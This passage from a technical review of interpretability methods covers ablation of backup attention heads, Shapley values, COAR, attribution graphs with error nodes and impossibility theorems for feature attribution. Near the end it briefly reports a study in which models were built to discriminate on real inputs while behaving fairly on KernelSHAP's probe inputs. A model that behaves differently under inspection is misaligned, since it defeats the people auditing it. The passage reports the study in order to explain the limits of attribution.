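| Conditional co-ablation, normalization frozen | 0.983 |

Comparing each head's effect before and after the removal matters most, because ranking heads only by their effect afterwards also favours heads that were already important. When normalization was frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their growth in effect and the other heads' scores fell, so rescaling doesn't explain the result. When each of 16 other sets of three heads was removed instead, causing similar damage, the average probability was only 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads.

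The ranking is less precise at the top, where four of the first eight heads are known backups. The test is also somewhat circular, because the original researchers identified the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second set of five dormant heads using only the intact model's attention patterns and direct shares. On this set, the method scored 0.983 and single removal scored 0.444, although three of the five heads were also in the original set.

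To test whether the selected heads carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the selected ones at their values from the intact model, so they couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57 with the known backups held, by 0.90 with the method's top eight and by 0.27 with eight random heads. Holding heads chosen by similarity of activity lowered it by 1.97, so this test shows that heads matter for the repaired output but not that they are the known backups.

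The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests with four types of primary head, the score's rank correlation with how much each head repaired averaged only 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten heads that the method selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, by an average factor of 6.70 across model families. A gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better, with a factor of 6.86.

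Conditional co-ablation needs two model evaluations per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. On one GPU, this took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-2 small's three primary heads, computing only the pairwise interactions would take about twice as many evaluations. The main practical limit of conditional co-ablation is that researchers must already know the primary set.

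### Averages over many removals

Other methods don't need a known primary set because they average over many combinations of components. Shapley values do this over all orderings. COAR, from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fits a linear model to the results of random removals. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, average over sets of removed components while holding some later components at their normal values. For the primary and its dormant backup, where the total is 1, the methods give:

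| Method | Primary | Backup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| COAR, removing 5% of components at a time | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 0.1 |
| Removing each alone, with the backup held when the primary is removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

#### Shapley values over components

Shapley values sum exactly to the total effect, but they can still mispredict the effect of removing only some components. If two redundant components each have a share of 0.5, the values predict an output of 0.5 after one is removed, but the true output is still 1. Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of compute. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, each sampled ordering takes 144 model runs in addition to the baseline, and many of these runs leave only a few heads working. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that Gong and colleagues mention, averages a neuron's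 effects over many combinations of neurons.

#### COAR

COAR repeatedly removes a random fraction of the components, records the output, and fits a constant plus one coefficient per component. It predicts the output after any removal by adding the constant and the coefficients of the remaining components. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is misspecified for a network whose components interact. Interactions change the fitted coefficients, and the effects that the coefficients don't capture remain as prediction error.

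COAR's coefficients depend on the fraction of components removed. In the toy case, removing the primary component matters only when the backup is also missing, which happens in about 5% of samples, so its coefficient is about 0.05. If the output needed both components, each coefficient would be about 0.95. COAR therefore distinguishes these two cases, for which Shapley values are the same, but it gives redundant components very low scores. It predicts that removing both will lower the output by about 0.1, when the true fall is 1. Random samples rarely reveal this error because only about 1 in 400 removes both components.

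Shah and colleagues tested how well COAR predicts a model's output after new random removals. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, they used 100,000 removals of 5% of the filters each. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing each filter alone. In a smaller network, the correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10% of the filters, the same share as in the data used to fit COAR, and 0.68 when they removed 15%. They report that COAR also makes useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

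A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for roughly 42% of the variation in the output, even after the best rescaling. Correlation is also unaffected by errors in scale or in the constant, so it doesn't test whether the coefficients sum correctly. The coefficients can still help with choosing components to remove. Removing eight filters selected with COAR lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy.

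#### Witness-integrated effects

McGrath and colleagues suggested that the theory of actual causality might help decide which component deserves credit when another would have replaced it, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt this idea. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's rock hits it instead. But if one also holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact.

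In a network, the fixed fact, called a witness, is a later component that the researcher pins to its value in the clean run so that it can't compensate for the patch. In GPT-2 small, pinning witnesses reversed the ranking of the primary and backup heads. Without pinning, patching the primary heads with values from another prompt had an effect of 0.14, and patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. With witnesses pinned, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60.

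Pinning a backup component shows the primary's effect only if removing the primary would otherwise change the backup's output. If A and B are always active and either is enough, pinning B leaves it active, so removing A still has no effect. Only removing both shows that they matter. The witness-integrated set effect therefore averages the noising effects of many sets of components, each with its own selection of witnesses. Patching one component while pinning everything after it gives its direct-path effect.

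Sampling enough sets for every component would take too much computation in large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train a method called JuntaLearner to find sets with large effects. Each attention head has an adjustable number that determines how likely the method is to select it. At each step, the method draws several sets, patches them and adjusts the numbers to favour sets with larger effects. It begins with large sets, which can include a component and its backup, and then moves to smaller ones to separate their members. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded during training, after rescaling and clipping. Because these scores aren't shares of the output, their sum can't be compared with the total to calculate a residual.

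Training time depends on the number of steps rather than the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. But on the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than separate patching.

COAR's test used random removals, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the highest-ranked heads on new prompts. They used three measures, averaged over circuit sizes with extra weight on small circuits:

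- Removal effect: the performance lost when patching the top heads, as a fraction of the loss when patching all heads.
- Faithfulness: the fraction of performance that remains when patching all the other heads.
- Specificity: the removal effect minus the average damage to other tasks.

The averages over five tasks in each of three models were:

| Ranking | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specificity |
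|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The first row has an advantage because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on each task and measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did only slightly better than patching heads separately, so its clearest benefit in this test was speed on the largest model. However, a statistical model fitted to the runs showed that training on shrinking sets worked better than training with single heads throughout.

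Pinning witnesses helped much less than the GPT-2 example suggests. Based on estimates from the same statistical model, pinning all eligible heads lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama, while on Qwen3-1.7B it raised specificity but lowered the other two. The default settings for all three models therefore pin no witnesses and account for backups only by patching several heads together.

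## Error terms in attribution graphs

A single attention head or MLP layer can do many unrelated jobs, so attributing a share of the output to the whole component may explain little. An attribution graph replaces the MLP layers with smaller, learned features and shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output on one prompt. The features miss some of what the MLP layers do, and the graph represents the missing part with separate error nodes.

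*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter and then through features that promote "DAG".

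### Building the graph

The method has four steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its hidden units are the features, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given input.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and subtract the transcoder's prediction from each MLP layer's actual output at every token. Each difference becomes an error node with a fixed value.
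3. Freeze the attention patterns (each head's attention weights) and the normalization divisors at their values on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each earlier node contributes to every active feature and to the output logits.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y is the MLP output there, then

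a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x)

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k → ℓ)·a(k)

error(ℓ) = y − ŷ(ℓ)

where a lists the feature activations and ŷ is the reconstructed output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs for models that already have trained transcoders.

With the largest transcoders, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's MLP layers with features and left out the error nodes, its predicted next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

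### Why each node's inputs sum exactly

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w is the change in t's preactivation (its value before the threshold) per unit of s, summed over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Token embeddings and error nodes also have outgoing edges, but error nodes have no incoming edges.

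With attention and normalization frozen, every step between two features is linear, so the edges into a node add up to its preactivation. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the method to image generators and write the sum with its constant:

h_t − b_t = Σ over sources s of A(s → t)

where h_t is the preactivation and b_t collects biases and other constants. The total to divide is therefore h_t − b_t, measured from a baseline where every source is zero.

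A graph with one token, two features and no constants shows how this works:

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 from the token | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 3 from feature 1, −1 from an error node | 2 |
| Logit | 6 from feature 2, 2 from feature 1, 2 from an error node | 10 |

The sums are exact by construction. They would be exact even if a transcoder had learned nothing and always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then carry the entire MLP output.

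Error nodes are also specific to the prompt. Suppose an MLP layer computes x² and a feature approximates it with 2x. At x = 3, the layer outputs 9 and the feature gives 6, so the error node is 3. If x changes to 4 while the error node stays at 3, the graph gives 8 + 3 = 11, but the layer outputs 16. Each new prompt requires new error nodes, attention patterns and divisors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

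### Interactions that leave no residual

An error node holds activity that the features failed to reconstruct. It is not an interaction term, and it can be large even if nothing interacts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

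Interactions inside frozen attention, by contrast, don't show up as errors. Suppose a head copies a value of 5 from an earlier word with an attention weight of 0.8, which adds 4 to a later feature. Without another feature, the weight would be only 0.2. The graph gives the copied value an edge of 4 and the other feature nothing, with no residual. Yet removing the other feature would lower the contribution from 4 to 1, and this difference of 3 is the interaction term of the two features.

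Even on simple prompts, an attribution graph can leave out why the model attended to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

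Each attention score is a product of terms from two positions, so researchers could attribute it to pairs of features, one from each position. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically. Frozen normalization also hides interactions, as it does in direct logit attribution.

Feature thresholds can also hide interactions between sources. If two sources each add 1 to a feature with a threshold of 1.5, the feature's activation is 2 when both are present and 0 when only one is. The whole activation is due to the interaction, but the graph shows two edges of 1 that sum exactly to the preactivation.

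### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe them as follows:

- The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or token embeddings rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output logit count for more.
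- The replacement score is the fraction of paths to the logit that start at a token embedding and run only through features.

In an unpruned graph, attributions sum exactly to the total whatever the completeness score is, so despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether they do.

To calculate the scores, one takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the sum of the absolute values entering the same node. A path's strength is the product of these fractions along it, and a node's influence on the logit is the combined strength of all paths between them. If the matrix A holds the fractions, then the matrix of influences is

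B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the small graph above, this gives:

| Node | Input from error nodes | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.6·0.75 = 0.65 |
| Feature 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Logit | 2/10 = 0.2 | 1, by convention |

completeness = (0.65·1 + 0.6·0.75 + 1·0.8) / (0.65 + 0.6 + 1) = 0.84

replacement = 0.2 + 0.6·0.75 = 0.65

The remaining 0.35 of the path strength starts at error nodes. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because an error at any step interrupts the explanation of everything before it. In a single chain of ten steps with 10% error at each step, completeness would be 0.90 and replacement would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

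Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary per-layer ones, each with 10 million features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Cross-layer features shorten the paths, which probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But the original model may take the longer path. In that example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer graph did not show this. A graph can therefore have a higher replacement score but be less faithful to the model's mechanism.

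Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers remove the least influential parts and count the removed nodes as errors. For another acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55. Pruning also creates a true residual, because the remaining edges no longer sum to the preactivation. In the image models of Mazur and colleagues, pruning removed about 90% of the edges and raised the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

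### Features for a whole conversation turn

Der and colleagues made graphs for long conversations smaller by training sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. With averaging, each node represents a feature over one turn instead of one token. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers, this reduces the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to 5,000.

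In a comparison of three kinds of features on 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, "nested" features had the highest completeness and replacement scores. In a nested set, one part reconstructs the turn's average and the full set reconstructs each token. Ordinary per-token features came second and turn-averaged features third, and this order held for conversations of two, four and six turns. Turn-averaged features thus make the graph smaller but leave more of the computation in error nodes.

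Both scores rose as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as longer conversations spreading the computation over more features, but didn't test them.

### Testing the predicted effects

The scores measure how much of a graph consists of features, but not whether changing a feature has the predicted effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72.

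Direct edges are easy to test successfully because, if attention stays frozen and the researcher measures the target before other features can respond, the linear formula nearly guarantees the predicted change. A harder test is whether the effect spreads through several features as the graph predicts. One layer after a change, the effects in the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen divisors are one reason. If so, the tests detect an interaction that is not visible in the sums.

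Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested direct and indirect effects separately in Qwen-3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" because the next word is "accountant". When the models wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activations of features for the planned word by five made "an" much more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and boosting the features made "an" less likely as often as more likely. Much of the effect therefore passes through later features, so the direct edge to the logit is a poor measure of a planning feature's importance.

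Der and colleagues ran 36,000 interventions on the strongest edges in their graphs. They added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of a turn and measured the change in the target. The change almost always had the predicted sign, and its size correlated with the edge weight, though less strongly for turn-averaged features. Some mismatch was inevitable because an edge weight depends on how active the source is, while the added vector always had the same length.

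As conversations got longer, the completeness and replacement scores rose but the correlations fell, so a graph with fewer errors doesn't necessarily have edges that predict interventions better.

### RelP: conserving the output through neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid error nodes by using the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features. An attribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. Ordinary gradients would leave a residual at each nonlinear step, so they use RelP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that changes how gradients pass backwards:

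- It treats a nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, its output divided by its input. The SiLU activation function turns an input of 1 into 0.731, but its gradient there is 0.928. Gradient times input would give 0.928, while the constant gives exactly 0.731.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations. For 2·3 = 6, each factor then gets 3 instead of 6.
- It blocks gradients through a head's queries and keys, so the value that the head copies gets all the credit for its output.

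If a network has no biases and every nonlinear step follows a rule that preserves total attribution, the shares passed back to the input tokens sum to the output. These rules leave no residual, but they don't remove the interactions. The halving rule splits a product's attribution equally between its two factors, as the Shapley value does with a baseline of zero. Blocking attribution through the queries and keys leaves out the computation that determined where the model attended.

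The neurons' shares do not sum to the output, because an early neuron's share includes its effect through later ones. By default, ADAG also drops neurons whose attribution does not exceed 0.5% of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits.

### Attribution graphs and computation

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that explaining an attribution graph differs from explaining a computational graph. A computational graph contains the operations that turn any input into an output, whereas an attribution graph contains the contributions on one input, which are not enough to calculate the output for another.

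The difference is clear in a saturated softmax, whose output is close to 0 or 1. If two possible answers have logits of 10 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.99995. The gradient is so small that gradient times input gives the first logit an attribution of only 0.0005, although lowering that logit to 0 would halve the probability. Replacing the softmax with a constant multiplier, as in RelP, gives an attribution of 0.99995, which matches the output. But if the logit fell to 5, the multiplier would give a probability of 0.5, while the softmax would give 0.993. Neither attribution includes the softmax function, so neither can replace it for calculating the probability at other logits.

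Bushnaq and colleagues also object that transcoders use different functions from the original network. This makes it hard to relate features to the network's weights, or to predict what an edit to those weights would do. They decompose the weights instead, writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

W·x = Σ over subcomponents c of U_c·(V_c·x) + Δ·x

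U_c and V_c are vectors learned for each subcomponent. Unlike an error node, Δ is the same for every prompt, so this sum is exact for any input x. But the sum covers only one matrix multiplication, and the subcomponents can still interact in the nonlinear steps that follow.

Training favours decompositions where each input needs few subcomponents and the others can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is a stricter test than removing them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They still connect the subcomponents in attribution graphs to explain particular outputs.

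## What an exact sum does and does not show

The edges of an attribution graph add up exactly even if its features have learned nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, observe that people nevertheless tend to consider complete methods more reliable than simpler ones. The argument for trusting them goes roughly like this:

1. The shares sum to the total.
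2. They therefore account for the whole output, with nothing missing or counted twice.
3. Each share is therefore what its feature contributed.
4. The shares therefore show which features matter and what would happen if one of them changed.

The second step doesn't follow, because the sum can be exact even when one share is too large and another is too small. The third doesn't follow either, because a single equation can't determine n separate numbers.

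Spreading the residual evenly makes any list of numbers complete. For x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the total is 3. The arbitrary shares 7, −4 and 3 sum to 6, so the residual is −3. Adding −1 to each share gives 6, −5 and 2, which sum to 3. This correction doesn't change the ranking of the features, so it can't fix a bad one.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that completeness is only one of several axioms. For example, spreading the residual may give a share to a feature the model ignores, which the null-player axiom forbids. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that is complete, symmetric and gives null players nothing, yet is useless for linear models. It divides the total equally among the features that are not null players. For x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero,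 it gives 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. This rule violates the linearity axiom, so the fourth step of the argument is worth testing on methods that are both complete and linear.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from a feature's share how the output responds when that feature changes. The user picks a feature, a distance δ and two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling with the feature. The user must then decide from the shares alone which behaviour the model has.

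Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both refer to the worst case over all models with that behaviour. A coin flip scores 1/2 on each, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. For any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of using the shares is better than guessing in the worst case. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's share must be what it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both qualify.

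The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond δ on both sides of its current value, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of that interval more than δ away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain every function that has the chosen behaviour within δ and continues outside that range in two linear pieces. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition if the behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

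Three single-feature models show why the theorem holds. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, δ is 0.2, and each model is linear between the points in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | −4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the share at f(1) − f(0), so every complete method gives these numbers. Models A and B have the same share, but raising the feature increases the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C are identical between 0.8 and 1.2, yet their shares are 1 and 5. By linearity, adding 3·x2 to each model leaves the share of x1 unchanged, so the example extends to more features.

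These models contain no interactions, so a better rule for dividing joint effects would not help. The share depends on the output at the baseline, but the user is asking about the output near the input.

The failure also occurs outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the share and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models for a range of baseline distributions.

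They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to detect whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

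The first task put SHAP and Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, because the test treated a high share as a reason to raise the feature. Even in a linear model, a share is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so a feature with a positive weight has a negative share whenever it lies below the baseline. Dividing the share by that difference would correct the sign. The wrong signs may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was the average value in the tables, than with each feature's minimum. The disadvantage does not affect the theorem, which covers every way of using the shares.

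Several questions remain outside the theorem:

- How far is the output from the baseline output? The total answers this exactly.
- What are the weights of a linear model? The shares divided by the distances give them.
- What does a very small change do? The gradient answers this wherever it exists.
- What does a particular larger change do? One can run the model and see. For ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

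*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary can't capture a highly nonlinear model. But model B isn't highly nonlinear, since it has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also argues that attribution to single features fails for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributing the output to groups instead. Grouping may help when features are correlated, but it can't help with model B, which has only one feature.

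### What users take the shares to mean

Kumar and colleagues give an example of how a person might be misled. A model computes a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the share of x is +2. This person knows that x is above average and that its share is positive, and may well conclude that raising x further would increase the score. But the score is already at its maximum, so raising x would lower it.

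If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, however large or small the feature is. At (10, 0.1, 1) the output is 1 and each share is 1/3. Raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would add only 1%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative here as the equal split is for a linear model. That is true for someone who wants to change the output, but the equal shares do reflect the fact that the expected output is zero if any one of the three values is unknown.

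Another objection is that Shapley values don't match what people accept as an explanation. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, whereas Shapley values explain why the model returned f(x) rather than its average output, which it may not return for any possible case. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People would name the temperature as the cause, because every long-winged beetle needs it. For a long-winged beetle with one mutation, compared with a baseline beetle that has neither that mutation nor the temperature, the Shapley values are 1/2 for the mutation and 1/2 for the temperature, and no complete and symmetric rule can give the temperature all the credit.

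Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of users. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Both findings are reasons for caution, but neither study isolates the effect of the exact sum on users' trust.

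Merrick and Taly suggest choosing the comparison deliberately, so that the shares explain why one applicant scored higher than another. Kumar and colleagues reply that each share would still be an average over many combinations of features and wouldn't correspond to any particular action. Frye and colleagues add causal knowledge, which solves some of the problems but makes the shares depend on how much the analyst knows. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values only in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

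### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is irrelevant to that prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

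Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

At (1, 1), x2 is irrelevant because fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x2. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4, so the attributions must sum to 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The expected output is 1 if only x1 is known and 5/4 if only x2 is known. Adding x1 therefore raises the expected output by 1/4 if x1 enters first and lowers it by 1/4 if it enters second, which gives x1 a Shapley value of 0. The attributions sum exactly to 1/4, but all of it is assigned to the irrelevant feature x2.

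Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features above three, there are yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest share of the credit. They do not prove that such cases are common. For four features, they prove that an irrelevant feature gets some credit in at least 249 of the 65,536 possible functions. They describe their lower bounds as loose, so the true number may be much higher.

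Relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance under any measure. They prove that, for discrete features, a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. This is a good argument for someone who wants to know how to change the decision. But Shapley values here measure how learning the features' values changes the expected output, and learning only that x2 = 1 raises it from 3/4 to 5/4.

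*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also proposes replacing the value function. One replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the example, x1 then gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets zero under this rule, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

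Both sets of shares are complete, but they divide different totals. The original shares sum to 1/4, the difference between the output and its average. The new ones sum to 1, which represents a guaranteed prediction. If the model's outputs were 100 times as large, the original shares would become 0 and 25, while the new ones would still be 1 and 0. The new shares show which features guarantee the prediction but not how much of the output each one accounts for, and an exact sum can't determine which of these a user needs.

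### What completeness is good for

Completeness is still useful in practice because it fixes the scale of the shares. Doubling every share would preserve the ranking, but the shares would no longer add up to the total. A share of 0.1 therefore has a unit, such as probability, and can be read as part of the total.

Checking the sum also helps detect missing credit, and this check isn't possible for a method that reports only a ranking. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input assigns x zero, and the residual of 1 reveals the mistake.

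The third advantage is that shares can be compared across applicants. If two applicants' shares use the same baseline and the same rule, their shares for income are parts of differences from the same starting score. Shares averaged over many applicants also sum to the average total. Within one explanation, one can add the shares of all the pixels in a region, but the sum may differ from the share the region would get as a single feature. For example, in x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values of x2 and x3 sum to 2/3, but if x2 and x3 were merged into one feature, it would get 1/2.

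Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging consensus in medicine and other high-stakes fields in favour of methods that are complete by design. It also favours reporting several methods side by side and having experts in the field evaluate the explanations.

### When methods disagree

Several methods often give several answers. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend three checks before treating this as a real disagreement:

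1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.

If the methods differ on any of these points, they may simply be answering different questions.

To prove the impossibility theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any number, they can construct a model with that behaviour to which every complete and linear method assigns that number. The methods can therefore agree perfectly and still give no information about how the output responds to a change. Sarpong and Commey also read the theorem as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the complete and linear methods agree on the models constructed in the proof.

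A developer can deliberately produce a misleading explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, which makes the explanations look fair. The sum would not reveal this, because KernelSHAP forces its shares to add up to the total.

### What to report with the sum

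Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Four of the items determine what a sum means: the output, the baseline, the value function, and the path or sampling of feature subsets. Changing any one of them can change the shares while leaving the residual at zero. For example, for x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes the Shapley values from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 2).

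Another item covers how the study defines its features and displays the shares. If a heatmap clips the shares or shows only their absolute values, the displayed values generally no longer add up to the total.

Other items on the checklist require evidence that the shares describe the model. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks that the attributions change. An exact sum can't replace this test, because a complete method also gives an exact sum for a random network. The checklist also includes a measure of faithfulness, such as how well the shares predict the effect of changes to the input, and a measure of stability.

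In their example report on a credit model, Sarpong and Commey state that the total concerns the probability of default, that the baseline is 1,000 reference samples, and that the calculation is exact. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how to read their shares of the total.

The checklist has no separate item for the residual. The closest item covers the approximation error, the number of samples or steps, and the random seeds. A study should also report the residual, in the units of the output, and state whether it comes from interactions, coarse integration, biases or pruning. If the method forces the sum to be exact, as KernelSHAP does, the study should state that too.
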